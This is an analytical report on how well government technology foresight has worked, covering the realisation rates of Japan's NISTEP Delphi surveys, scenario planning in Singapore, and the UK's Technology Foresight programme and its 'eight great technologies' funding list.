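Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance. In 1986 physicists discovered a class of them that works at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. A few months before the discovery, some respondents to a Japanese survey had written comments suggesting that such materials might come early. Yokoo and Koshiba say that the survey's combined result could not reflect those comments.

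NISTEP responded by basing its main analysis of the tenth survey on the first round, before feedback had pulled the answers together. That preserves more of the disagreement, but it does not help officials decide which minority to believe. Before the event, an expert who expects a technology in two years may look as eccentric as one who expects it in forty. It would help more if the organisers asked people with unusual answers for their reasons and published these beside the median. A research ministry could then check, for example, a comment about a promising laboratory result.

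### How NISTEP judged its first five surveys

The surveys from 1971 to 1992 each had 644 to 1,149 topics and 1,316 to 2,482 respondents. In late 2009, twelve expert panels that NISTEP had set up for its ninth survey classed each topic as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. The people assessing the old forecasts were therefore also taking part in the new ones.

Yokoo reports that about 70% of the topics had come true fully or partially. Cuhls, a German foresight researcher who worked with NISTEP on two of its surveys, gives similar rates for each of the first four surveys: 69%, 68%, 73% and 66%. Japanese experts usually chose topics that came true at least in part, which is a respectable result for questions about the next 30 years.

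The 70% figure does not measure whether technologies arrived when experts predicted, although predicting dates is what distinguishes these surveys from horizon scans. The panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because they often found it hard to say exactly when something, such as "widespread use", had happened. A technology that experts expected in 1980 and that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as much as one that arrived on time.

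The category of partial realisation is also generous. Judges could use it when a topic had come true in part or from some points of view. The 1992 survey included a forecast that human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget, dated to 2016. The panels judged this partially realised by 2009, although the planet was then taking in more heat than it gave off. They also judged a direct brain-computer interface partially realised, a verdict that is easier to defend because working prototypes existed.

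Results varied by field. Health, life science, environment and safety topics had the highest realisation rates when partial realisations counted. Information and communications technology had a high share of full realisations. Transport and energy did poorly on both measures. Topics that experts expected soon were more likely to be realised than distant ones, so the dates gave some information about the order of developments even if they were often wrong.

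Experts were too pessimistic about many distant topics. The five surveys were each assessed some 20 years later, and in each survey 20 to 30% of the topics forecast for after the assessment had already come true, at least partially. The 1992 survey had 46 life science topics that experts expected after 2010, and the judges considered 29 of them fully or partially realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo suggests that experts were too quick to assume that anything in life science would take a long time. The generous partial category may also explain some of this, because all 13 of the topics that arrived more than five years early were only partially realised.

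Topics failed most often because of technical difficulty. The judges cited it for more than 75% of the failures in medicine, including a vaccine against HIV, which experts in 1992 had expected by 2003. Cost was a frequent obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology. Experts had expected a way to dispose of solidified high-level nuclear waste by 2009, and the judges blamed its absence on social problems. In communications, a rival technology had often met the same need first.

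Cuhls objects to this way of counting, because a forecast may fail when officials read it and stop supporting the technology. A forecast may also help to bring about its own success. Cuhls says that in 1972 Japanese ministries, acting on the Delphi results, signalled to companies that they should bet on the fax machine. Both effects make the realisation rate harder to interpret. But the reasons that NISTEP's judges recorded suggest that deliberate abandonment explains few of the failures, and it does not explain the lack of an HIV vaccine, which was still wanted in Japan.

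The surveys had real success in forecasting network services. In 1971 experts expected a worldwide computer system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to overseas databanks by 1987. In 1987 they expected a nationwide system for trading second-hand goods by 1994. In 1992 they expected that by 2005 people would search electronic libraries of text, pictures and films, and distant members of the public would share a virtual space. All of these services appeared, some close to the forecast date. The online world Second Life opened in 2003 and YouTube in 2005, while Yahoo's auction site, which became Japan's main online market for used goods, started in 1999, five years late.

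None of the topics mentioned the internet. Experts in 1992 expected the digital telephone standard ISDN to connect almost every country by 2004, but the internet made that unnecessary. They correctly predicted what people would want to do, but not which network they would use. Solar power forecasts also went wrong on the specific technology. Experts in 1971 correctly expected cell materials with an efficiency above 20% by 1984. Later panels forecast large amorphous silicon cells of that efficiency, first for 1998 and then for 2004, but these never arrived. NISTEP stopped naming the material in its ninth survey. A topic that describes a use is more likely to come true because a different technology can still fulfil it, but it is less helpful to a ministry deciding which technology to fund.

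### The falling share of full successes

The steady figure of about 70% hides a decline. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* ("Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey") compares how judges rated each survey roughly 20 years after the experts answered. Its publisher, the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), has long helped NISTEP run the surveys.

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised | Share of topics expected relatively soon |
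|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

Between the first and fifth surveys, the share of topics that came fully true fell from 28% to 10%, but the share that came true at least partly rose slightly.

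The obvious explanation is that the questions became harder. Experts expected about a quarter of the topics in the first survey to be realized relatively soon, but hardly any in the fifth. The share of topics about widespread use also rose from 19% to 27%, and the share about explaining a phenomenon rose from 1% to 6%. The institute points out that widespread use depends on society as well as technology and is hard to judge, so assessors often rate such topics as only partly realized.

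The loss of near-term topics probably accounts for much of the fall but not all of it. For it to be the only cause, about nine in ten of those topics would have to have come fully true, which is implausible. The second survey also had more near-term topics than the first but fewer full successes. Experts may have become less accurate, or they may have had fewer easily foreseen technologies left to predict than in 1971. The institute argues in its defence that the few topics from the fifth survey that came fully true were important.

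Different judges may also have applied different standards. In 1994 assessors counted 84% of the second survey's topics as at least partially realised. Cuhls gives 68% for the same survey, in figures that must date from 2004 or later because they include the fourth survey. Technologies seldom disappear once realised, so either the later judges were stricter or the two counts covered different topics. This 16-point gap is nearly as large as the fall from 28% to 10%, so the decline should not carry too much weight.

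NISTEP later paid the same institute to assess the next group of topics. 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) ("Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology") covers 1,596 topics. Most come from the seventh survey of 2001, 384 appeared only in the sixth, and 147 were topics from the fifth that earlier judges had marked as unrealised. The realisation rate was again about 70%. *科学技術の中長期展望に対する評価* (黒木 and 横尾, 2023) is NISTEP's own evaluation of the surveys' topics after 20 years.

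The institute's researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then sent doubtful cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and finally consulted people who had worked on earlier surveys. Written evidence is better than panel opinion alone because outsiders can check it, although companies write press releases to make their products sound finished. The researchers also counted a topic as partially realised if its definition was unclear but it had come about to some extent, so vague wording can raise the score.

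### Other tests of long-range forecasts

Researchers outside Japan have reached very different figures. The least favorable come from Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, who did test the dates. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close enough to the predicted year, within 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. For example, a technology predicted in 2010 for 2030 had to arrive within six years of 2030, between 2024 and 2036.

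*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead did. Long-range forecasts did worse even though the rule allows them a larger error, six years either way for a forecast 20 years ahead compared with 18 months for one five years ahead. Fye and colleagues drew partly on government documents, which they found harder to interpret than other sources but about equally accurate. They also concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when, which fits the Japanese record.

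The rule would reverse some of NISTEP's results. Under it, a 1996 forecast of cloned livestock for 2015 succeeds only if it comes true between about 2009 and 2021. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, more than a decade too early, so the forecast fails under the rule but counts as realised on NISTEP's scale.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) assessed forecasts of technology by 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published in 1967. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields.

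Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected 81 forecasts of military technology for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a Brookings Institution scholar, the papers of a US Army project and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Only the army project, which supplied 14 of the forecasts, was a government exercise. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

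| Review | Who made the forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokoo | Experts in Japanese government surveys, 1971–1992 | Full or partial realisation by 2009, whatever the predicted year | About 70% |
| Albright | Two think-tank authors, 1967 | Correct by 2000 | About 80% in computing and communications, under 50% elsewhere |
| Fye and colleagues | Government and other sources | Arrival within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
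| Kott and Perconti | Five publications, one from a government project, 1991–2000 | A tested system, a product on sale or experimental use, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 |

Most of the disagreement over how accurate these surveys are comes from the scoring rules. Suppose experts in 2010 forecast that 100 technologies would arrive in 2030. Twenty arrive in full between 2024 and 2036, 15 arrive in full outside those years, 35 arrive in part, and 30 do not arrive. A researcher who requires full arrival within the window will report 20% accuracy. One who ignores the date will report 35%, and one who also counts partial arrivals will report 70%, or about 53% if they get half credit.

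The choice of forecasts also affects the results. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, and turned cautious ones, such as "possible, if research succeeds", into plain predictions. They required only a working system, while many Japanese topics required widespread use. Their list also included forecasts that nearly contradicted each other. One writer expected no laser weapons on ground or air vehicles, while two others expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflicted in the same way. When forecasts conflict like this, at least one is almost bound to be right, but that is little evidence that an army could have known which to believe.

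A success rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In a study that Kott and Perconti cite, forecasters in 1981 sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that would happen and nine that would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Coin tosses would get nine right on average and do at least as well as the forecasters only about one time in twenty, so the 72% shows some skill. The Japanese topics are nearly all things that experts thought would happen, so nobody can say how much better 70% is than a sensible guess.

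These success rates also exclude technologies that the forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation and warn that failing to predict a weapon is "just as serious" as predicting one that never arrives. Yokoo likewise accepts that the Japanese surveys may have missed important technologies.

### Why information technology does better

Kott and Perconti found, as Albright did, that forecasts about information technology were more accurate. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 36 of the 38 forecasts about information technology were right, compared with 30 of the 43 about physical technologies. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. The Japanese results agree only in part. Information technology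 led when only fully realised forecasts were counted, but health and life science were among the leaders when partly realised ones were included.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing power had been rising and its cost falling for years, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. Kott and Perconti consider the reasons "far from obvious", but the failures NISTEP recorded support a second explanation. Energy and transport projects need expensive construction, and some need public consent, while a better chip improves every device that uses it. Software developers can also try many methods of providing the same service, so a forecast about the service does not depend on any one method working.

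If the steady trend is the main reason, the advantage lies with forecasts that extend a measured trend, not with information technology forecasts in general. Experts in 1992 also expected that by 2009 software-checking methods would make it quick to write large, error-free programs. No falling cost curve supported that date, and in 2009 NISTEP's judges marked the topic as unrealised because of technical difficulty.

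## Scenario planning in Singapore

Unlike Delphi panels, which predict the year a development will occur, scenario planners set dates aside and ask what a government should do when it cannot tell which of several futures is coming. By 2017 Singapore had written six sets of national scenarios and trained thousands of public servants in the method, according to *Foresight 2017* (2017), a publication of its Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF).

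### The method Singapore took from Shell

Shell began using scenarios in the late 1960s and became known for them after it responded well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. Planners who follow its method begin with a question that matters to the organisation, which they usually find by interviewing its leaders. They then list the forces driving change. In the second volume of *Conversations for the Future*, written in 2017, the CSF separates the critical uncertainties among these forces from predetermined elements, which change slowly and appear in every scenario.

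The two critical uncertainties used as axes should be roughly independent. If one tends to change with the other, some of the four combinations are hardly plausible, and planners learn little from them. After testing policies against the four scenarios, the planners agree on signposts, which are observable events that would suggest one scenario is becoming more likely.

Suppose a transport ministry has to decide whether to buy driverless buses. Most people who will be of working age in 15 years have already been born, so a shortage of bus drivers is close to certain and goes into every scenario. The ministry does not know how soon the buses will run safely with no staff on board, or whether passengers will accept them. These two uncertainties become the axes. The table gives invented gains and losses, in millions of dollars, for two options compared with continuing to hire drivers.

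| Option | Early and accepted | Early but resisted | Late but accepted | Late and resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the whole fleet now | +300 | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Try one route and write licensing rules | +150 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

The trial would lose no more than $50 million in any scenario, so a scenario workshop would probably favour it. The ministry could then watch for signposts, such as another city licensing buses with no staff on board, and buy more buses when those signposts appeared.

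If the three bad scenarios are equally likely, buying the fleet is better on average when the good scenario has more than an even chance. The exercise does not estimate that chance, so officials who choose the trial have either guessed that it is lower or decided that they cannot afford the larger loss. Both options would also suffer in an epidemic that emptied the buses, as happened in many cities in 2020, and neither axis covers that possibility.

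Singapore published two scenarios in 1997 and built three for 2035, so it does not always fill in all four quadrants of a scenario matrix. *The 30-Year History of Singapore's Foresight Planning*, a critical account from RSPRC, a risk research centre at National Taiwan University, points out that the government does not explain publicly how it gets from driving forces to scenarios.

### Why the government kept adding tools

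Peter Ho, who later founded the CSF, suggested trying Shell's method in the 1980s, when he was a deputy secretary in the defence ministry. The ministry had to plan equipment purchases 10 to 15 years ahead, so its officials already needed a way to think about that period. According to the first volume of *Conversations for the Future* (2011), the government began wider trials in 1991 and approved the method for long-term policy in 1993. Its planners spent time with Shell's team in London before the work moved to the Prime Minister's Office.

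The first national scenarios, in 1997, were about whether Singaporeans felt attached to the country. The planners chose this subject because they noticed, while preparing the scenarios, that senior officials followed geopolitics and the economy closely but gave less thought to national attachment. In "Hotel Singapore", the economy thrives while people come and go like guests. In "A Home Divided", Singaporeans identify with their own communities more than with the nation.

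The shocks of 1997 to 2003, among them the September 11 attacks, left Ho with "an uneasy feeling about the methodology". He thought scenario planners tended to assume that the forces they already perceived would continue in a straight line, which left out sudden breaks. The exercises were also slow. Each national set of scenarios took about two years, and planners had little chance to update it along the way.

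In 2004 the government started the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme (RAHS), a set of computer tools that analysts in different agencies use to search for weak signals and share their findings. One inspiration was Total Information Awareness, an American defence research programme that aimed to connect vast numbers of databases. Officials expected RAHS to make surprises rarer and smaller, not to end them. They also began a government-wide register of risks that year. Some senior officials said the early version produced an incomprehensible "spaghetti bowl" of connected problems, and later versions covered only a few national risks.

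Better searching does not help if officials dismiss what it finds. In his 2010 Civil Service College essay, Ho asked why the government was "still not fully adept in anticipating the future" after years of workshops, and he blamed habits of mind as well as tools. People notice facts that fit what they already believe, and groups push out mavericks. A planner who describes a radically different future may seem out of touch with reality, and so has a reason to tone it down.

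Singapore's planners start by interviewing ministers and permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in each ministry, and later ask them to comment on the driving forces and scenarios. This makes leaders more likely to use the result, but it also lets them help choose the questions and object to the findings of an exercise that should challenge their assumptions.

The government founded the CSF in 2009 partly to deal with this problem. It told the new centre to challenge conformist thinking and to combine scenarios with RAHS and risk management. The centre's toolkit, Scenario Planning Plus, includes war games and backcasting, in which participants imagine a future they want or fear and work out how the country could get there. The CSF's *Our Approach* still describes scenario planning as the core.

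The CSF collects "emerging strategic issues" to look for shocks that present trends do not suggest. It gathered 50 over six months in 2009, and 49 over 18 months in a second exercise that began in 2013. Senior officials ranked them by impact, likelihood and how much each would surprise the government. The CSF then decided that 18 months was too long and began producing a few issues every quarter. In the round it described in 2017, it collected 40 issues, judged 18 high in both impact and surprise, and commissioned longer studies of nine.

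When senior officials vote on what would surprise them, they may give an issue a low mark because they cannot picture it, even though such an issue would surprise them most. The CSF partly allows for this by continuing to watch the issues that officials rank low.

### Technologies anticipated and missed

The CSF's most specific claim of success with technology concerns work by another team, the futures group at the trade ministry. In 2010 the group studied how younger people would work and described the rise of "free agents". The CSF later called this description prescient because of the gig economy. The timing was good, since Uber carried its first passengers in San Francisco that year and reached Singapore in 2013. But the American writer Daniel Pink had popularised the idea of free agents more than a decade earlier, and he meant independent professionals who choose their clients. App drivers,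 by contrast, depend on a company that sets their fares, and this dependence later required regulation. The manpower ministry's futures unit studied platform workers in 2017, and Parliament passed a law to protect them in 2024.

The trade ministry's group also deserves credit for studying large-scale data collection in 2007, before "big data" was a common phrase. The CSF's summary of the study mentions only opportunities. In 2018 hackers stole the personal details of 1.5 million patients from Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. The CSF had included cyber-terrorism in its 2011 examples of emerging issues, so the government was aware of the threat of attacks, although these hackers wanted information rather than destruction.

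The same examples included human augmentation, the use of technology to improve healthy people's abilities. It appeared again among the driving forces for 2035. So far it has been a false alarm, much like fusion in the British scans.

Officials were right that driverless vehicles would arrive but expected them too soon. The transport ministry set up a futures unit in 2013 that studied them, helped to arrange trials and served as the secretariat of a national committee. In 2017 the government announced that driverless buses would run in three new districts from 2022. It did not choose operators for driverless shuttles in Punggol, one of those districts, until 2025.

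Officials are fairly open about what they missed, but they mostly discuss financial crises, terrorism and disease rather than technologies. RSPRC lists 18 driving forces for 2035, which outsiders can compare with later events. The four that concern technology (human augmentation, human substitution, control of information and the future of the internet) are so broad that most developments in computing would fit one of them. None of the 18 names biotechnology or epidemics, though within a few years Covid-19 had closed Singapore's borders and messenger RNA vaccines had helped to reopen them.

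Singapore's government had put a pandemic on its risk map by 2011, but it had not prepared for an outbreak in the dormitories that housed migrant workers. Crowding there made the virus hard to stop, and dormitory residents accounted for more than nine in ten of the infections that Singapore recorded in 2020.

The September 11 attacks may also have surprised Singapore's planners less than official lists of shocks imply. According to the government, whose account RSPRC repeats, planners were trying to persuade colleagues that terrorism was a likely future when the attacks happened. If so, the scenarios covered terrorism but came too late to be of use. This account is the planners' own recollection, and they did not publish a draft from before the attacks.

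### Decisions linked to the scenarios

Most claims that scenarios changed policy come from *Conversations for the Future*, an official history written after the event. The table separates claims that dated facts establish from claims that depend on officials' accounts.

| Decision | What the dated record shows | What depends on officials' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries must review their strategies against the national scenarios (1997) | The official history gives the year of approval | That the reviews mattered; the history names no strategy that changed as a result |
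| A national centre for volunteering (1999) | It opened two years after scenarios about weak community ties | That the scenarios led to it; a large public consultation on similar themes reported the same year |
| RAHS (2004) | It followed shocks that scenarios had not prepared the government for | That the shocks made Ho doubt scenario planning |
| Better relations between citizens and foreigners (after 2010) | The government had already created a National Integration Council in 2009 | That the 2010 scenarios anticipated the need |
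| Advice on the future economy (2017) | The committee that wrote it received the CSF's driving forces | Whether the driving forces changed any recommendation |

The evidence on RAHS is the strongest, because Ho was describing his own reasons for a programme he helped to create. It shows that officials learned from the failure of scenarios, and the result was another foresight tool. The claim about foreigners is the weakest. The scenario "Brittle Red Dot" described a society torn apart by xenophobia, but the government had already been worried enough to set up a council.

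"Hotel Singapore" is the most famous of the stories. Writing in *Foresight and Policy* as a lead strategist at the CSF, Kuah (2013) called the 1997 scenarios "extremely prescient". RSPRC also says they came true, and cites a member of Parliament who passed on a young man's complaint that the country was becoming like "a 6 star hotel". Census figures give some support to the claim that the scenarios came true. The share of the population without citizenship or permanent residence rose from 19% in 2000 to 26% in 2010.

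That growth came largely from the government's own decisions about work permits. Leaders did much of what their own planners had warned against. They may have judged, legitimately, that economic growth was worth the strain, but it is hard to say that the scenario succeeded both in anticipating the problem and in guiding decisions.

### Did scenarios change how officials think?

Supporters regard changing officials' thinking as the main purpose of the exercises, and a list of decisions would not show whether they did so. The best evidence that they did comes from the 1997 exercise, in which the planners discovered, before writing any scenarios, that their leaders were neglecting social questions. At a workshop in 2010, several senior officials said that backcasting had raised social issues they had not considered. Over a thousand public officers have played a game based on the 2035 scenarios,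 in which they compete for money and social connections as citizens of three different Singapores. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, considers this kind of training central to Singapore's system and reports that officials' career success correlates with their skill at foresight.

But much of this evidence comes from people who ran the exercises or took part in them. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, a review of research on scenario planning, describes published success stories as "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" because they reveal nothing about the method's limits or how it works. In Singapore, the public sees only a few scenarios, "in a simplified and sterilized form", according to Kenneth Paul Tan, a Singaporean political scientist quoted by RSPRC. This secrecy may help officials discuss unpleasant futures candidly, but it also prevents outsiders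 from checking the full scenarios against events.

Some official writing suggests that the habit did not spread evenly. ETHOS's *The Future of Futures* (2010), an opinion piece in the civil service's journal, said that futures teams differed widely in competence and urged them to deliver their work in time for budget decisions. By then ministries had supposedly been reviewing their strategies against the scenarios for 13 years. The CSF's *Conversations for the Future* also says that Singapore would have responded less aggressively to swine flu in 2009 without its experience of SARS, which credits a real epidemic rather than a scenario with changing how officials behaved.

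Singapore's general administrative strength is another possible explanation for its results. The government pays senior officials well, and one party has held power since 1959, so ministers can plan beyond the next election. Kuah writes that it would be naive to think policymakers ignored the future before they had scenarios. The country's industrialisation drive began decades before the first national scenarios. Such a government might cope well with shocks and also run a good scenario unit, without the unit being the reason it copes.

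The method may also work best in organisations already willing to change. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and finds that interviews beforehand can show how receptive an organisation will be. It links failure to strategic inertia, in which managers defend a failing strategy, put off hard choices or pass responsibility to others. If that is right, another government could copy Singapore's workshops and get much less from them.

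### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

Controlled research can test part of the favourable view without relying on participants to say that a workshop helped them. The early experiments used students and produced conflicting results. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that business students in one study gave wider forecast ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In another, psychology students became more confident than a control group.

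Phadnis and colleagues instead studied executives, government planners and other experts. The researchers wrote four scenarios with the two-axis method and used them in one-day workshops at three American transport agencies. Participants judged investments such as roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon, once before seeing any scenario and again after hearing how the investments fared in all the scenarios used that day.

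Participants changed 55% of their judgements in the first workshop and 69% in the second, but their overall confidence barely changed. On a scale where 1 means certainty, the second group averaged 0.811 before and 0.814 after. In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to different kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring funding for specific projects, the least flexible choice, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the two most flexible choices rose from 20% to 34%.

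The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. People often answer differently when asked the same question twice, so some judgements would have changed anyway. The second group also rated their confidence on seven levels instead of four, which alone could produce more changes. Random changes would tend to cancel out, so they are less likely to explain the shift towards flexibility. But the questionnaire identified the more flexible choices, and participants may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for.

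Each participant spent the morning on one scenario, assigned at random within each type of employer, before the groups met together. In the second workshop, 63% of participants' changes of opinion were favourable when their group had voted the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had voted the investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. These results suggest that the content of a scenario affects judgement, but they are partly circular because the same people supplied both the votes and the opinions.

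Participants who were most certain at the start changed only about 36% of their judgements. These are the people scenario planners most need to reach, and a government's senior leaders may well include many of them.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) comes closest to a direct comparison of scenarios with forecasting. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well over the whole range of uncertainties.

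Scenarios therefore probably lead people towards more adaptable policies, at least on the day they discuss them. Phadnis and colleagues did not measure how long the effect lasted, and their participants did not have to answer for the decisions. The morning sessions also suggest a risk for governments, because if experts move towards whichever future they have just spent hours discussing, badly chosen scenarios could change their minds as easily as good ones.

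## Foresight and the choice of research to fund

Scenario workshops can change officials' opinions without any visible effect on a budget. The effect of priority technology lists on spending is easier to trace, because a government that draws one up usually intends to fund the technologies on it. It is harder to tell whether foresight determined what went on the list or gave a respectable reason to fund what people already wanted.

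### How a list reaches a budget

Officials usually draw up a priority list by filtering the results of scans and surveys. The science minister, David Willetts, drew up Britain's best-known list, the "eight great technologies" of 2012–13. Willetts (2013) wrote in *Eight Great Technologies* that each one had to be an important scientific advance in which Britain had a distinctive capability, and had to be far enough along for people to see commercial opportunities.

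Once a foresight exercise has listed priority subjects, a government can open a fund only to projects on those subjects, press existing research funders to change their spending, or use the list to ask the finance ministry for more money. Under a convention called the Haldane principle, British ministers leave the choice of individual research projects to the research councils, but they do decide on large buildings and equipment, and on which broad technologies to help companies develop. A minister's list therefore mostly affects spending on items such as supercomputers, new institutes and business grants.

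### The 1994–95 Technology Foresight programme

After the programme's fifteen panels reported in 1995, a steering group under the government's chief scientific adviser drew up 27 priorities, such as catalysis and materials, that cut across the panels' subjects. The organisers had made every panel run a Delphi survey, and thousands of people took part, but the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found that the panels made little use of the answers. Panel members admitted that the process behind the priorities was somewhat subjective and depended on who sat on each panel and how much time they had.

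The clearest effect on spending came from a new fund called Foresight Challenge, which offered £40 million over three years for joint research by universities and companies on subjects the programme had flagged. More than 500 teams applied in the first round, and the fund could afford 24. The government also limited LINK, an older joint research scheme, to foresight priorities, and LINK then started 15 projects with £67.5 million of public money. The foresight priorities clearly affected who got the money in both schemes, but critics pointed out that the trade and industry department had recently cut its technology budget by much more than these funds were worth.

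The programme had less effect on larger budgets, including those of the research councils, even though the councils reported to the office that ran it. Other departments responded weakly, and the committee that coordinated them looked at little beyond their research priorities, although the panels had also raised many points about regulation. Ministers had relied on companies to turn the priorities into products, but the message seemed not to reach the boardrooms of large firms, or small firms at all. Progress on a priority often depended on one part-time volunteer, who had to bring the partners together and then persuade a department to pay.

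Most people involved agreed that the programme had succeeded in bringing academics and industrialists together. That may have been valuable, but it could have happened even if the priorities were wrong. The parliamentary reviewers also warned that tying funds to the original list would fix the agenda as it looked in 1994. Nanotechnology was missing from that list, but 18 years later it was part of one of the eight great technologies.

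### The eight great technologies

In 2010 the government cut capital spending on science by 41%, from £873 million to £514 million a year. The Treasury then began to release extra money at short notice, so a minister with a persuasive list had a good chance of getting some of it. In *The Eight Great Technologies 10 years on*, his 2023 review of the list, Willetts recalls spending the summer of 2012 turning expert advice into priorities a layman could understand, with "my eyes on securing funding" in that year's Autumn Statement.

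Some of the advice came from the 2012 edition of the Government Office for Science's technology review, which the office had updated for Willetts. He thought the review was excellent, but that its 53 technologies were too many and some were very narrow. He also used a 2010 strategy from the Technology Strategy Board, now Innovate UK, and advice from the research councils. Willetts then drafted the speech in which George Osborne, the finance minister, presented the eight technologies to the Royal Society in November 2012. Osborne announced £600 million for them the next month, and the money was protected for five years.

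Accounts differ on who chose the technologies. Willetts says he "particularly drew on" the foresight review. Osborne credited the science community, the research councils and the Technology Strategy Board in *Speech by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rt Hon George Osborne MP*, and did not mention the review. Research Councils UK (2012) launched its own framework for capital investment as part of the same speech. *Eight Great Technologies*, an article on the programme by the Oxford researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), describes the investment as "led by input from the research councils".

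The list suggests that foresight had some influence on the choice but did not determine it. In 2010 the Government Office for Science had singled out three changes as potentially transformative. None of them became one of the eight headings, although the office's "web of data" has something in common with big data. The list did include energy, new materials and regenerative medicine, which the office had ranked just below those three, and satellites, which the 2012 review had left out.

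Public money had also reached most of these fields before Osborne's speech, as figures from the speech, Willetts's pamphlet and a later audit show.

| Technology | Public support that came before the list |
|---|---|
| Big data and energy-efficient computing | £145 million for high-performance computing in October 2011 |
| Satellites | £21 million for a radar satellite in December 2011 |
| Robotics | Over £50 million in five years for unmanned aircraft |
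| Synthetic biology | Research council grants and a national roadmap |
| Regenerative medicine | £40 million for a national strategy |
| Agricultural science | About £400 million a year for food and farming |
| Advanced materials | £50 million for graphene in October 2011 |
| Energy storage | A share of a £500 million energy research programme |

This is partly a result of the criteria. A country usually has a distinctive capability in a technology because someone has already paid for research on it, so criteria that require such a capability favour fields that funders already support. That may be a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it leaves foresight little room to change which research is funded.

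The list could still have increased the amounts. FCDO's *Eight great technologies* (2013), a blog post by British diplomats in Canada, lists £150 million for computing in 2011–12 and a further £189 million in the 2012 Autumn Statement. The best evidence that foresight itself made a difference concerns robotics. In 2012, the Government Office for Science had given more prominence to service robots, which work alongside people. Willetts cites that finding in his pamphlet and, in the next sentence, promises robotics research a share of the new money.

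### How the government spent the money

The closest thing to an independent assessment is the National Audit Office's *BIS's capital investment in science projects* (2016), which examined how the business department, BIS, chose science projects but did not judge the science. The auditors found that BIS had no plan for ranking projects before 2014, even though it announced nearly £1.7 billion of unexpected extra spending between 2011 and 2014. The research councils had ranked large projects against published criteria in 2007 but dropped the exercise after the 2010 cuts.

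For the £189 million big data programme, officials compared spending the money immediately with doing nothing, waiting, or looking for other funds later. They chose to spend it immediately because it was only available for a limited time. The business case did not estimate running costs. For the National Graphene Institute, the department told the auditors that considering alternatives would not have been relevant because the government had already announced the investment.

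A list of promising fields cannot show which laboratory to build or whether anyone can afford to run it. The House of Lords science committee made a similar complaint in *Scientific Infrastructure* (2013), which said the mapping of future needs was useful but not a "prioritised, costed, long term strategy". The process has since improved. The National Audit Office's follow-up report, *UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags*, found that the science department and the national research funder were "making headway" in managing facilities to support government priorities.

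### How the choices look now

In his 2023 review, Willetts called the eight technologies "still not a bad list" and said it proved wrong the sceptics who thought governments could not identify important technologies. He was candid about several failures but was hardly a neutral judge, since at the time he chaired the UK Space Agency, sat on the board of the national research funder and co-chaired a fund that invested in synthetic biology.

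None of the eight technologies looks like a foolish choice, but headings as broad as "advanced materials" or "energy and its storage" were unlikely to become irrelevant in ten years. By Willetts's count, six of the eight appear in a 2021 law that lists 17 sensitive parts of the economy in which buyers must tell the government about certain takeovers. Later lists were not independent confirmation, however. The government named five priority technologies in 2023, and Willetts suspected that telecoms and semiconductors were among them because one of the departments merged into the new science department already had experts on both.

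Willetts's later account also makes the list look slightly more prescient than it was. In 2023 he summarised his original reasoning as a plan to invest in "AI and big data", among other things, but the eight propositions that open his 2013 pamphlet mention data, robots and efficient computing, not AI. He does concede that he was too optimistic about Britain's advantage in software that needs less energy, and that raw computing power turned out to matter more.

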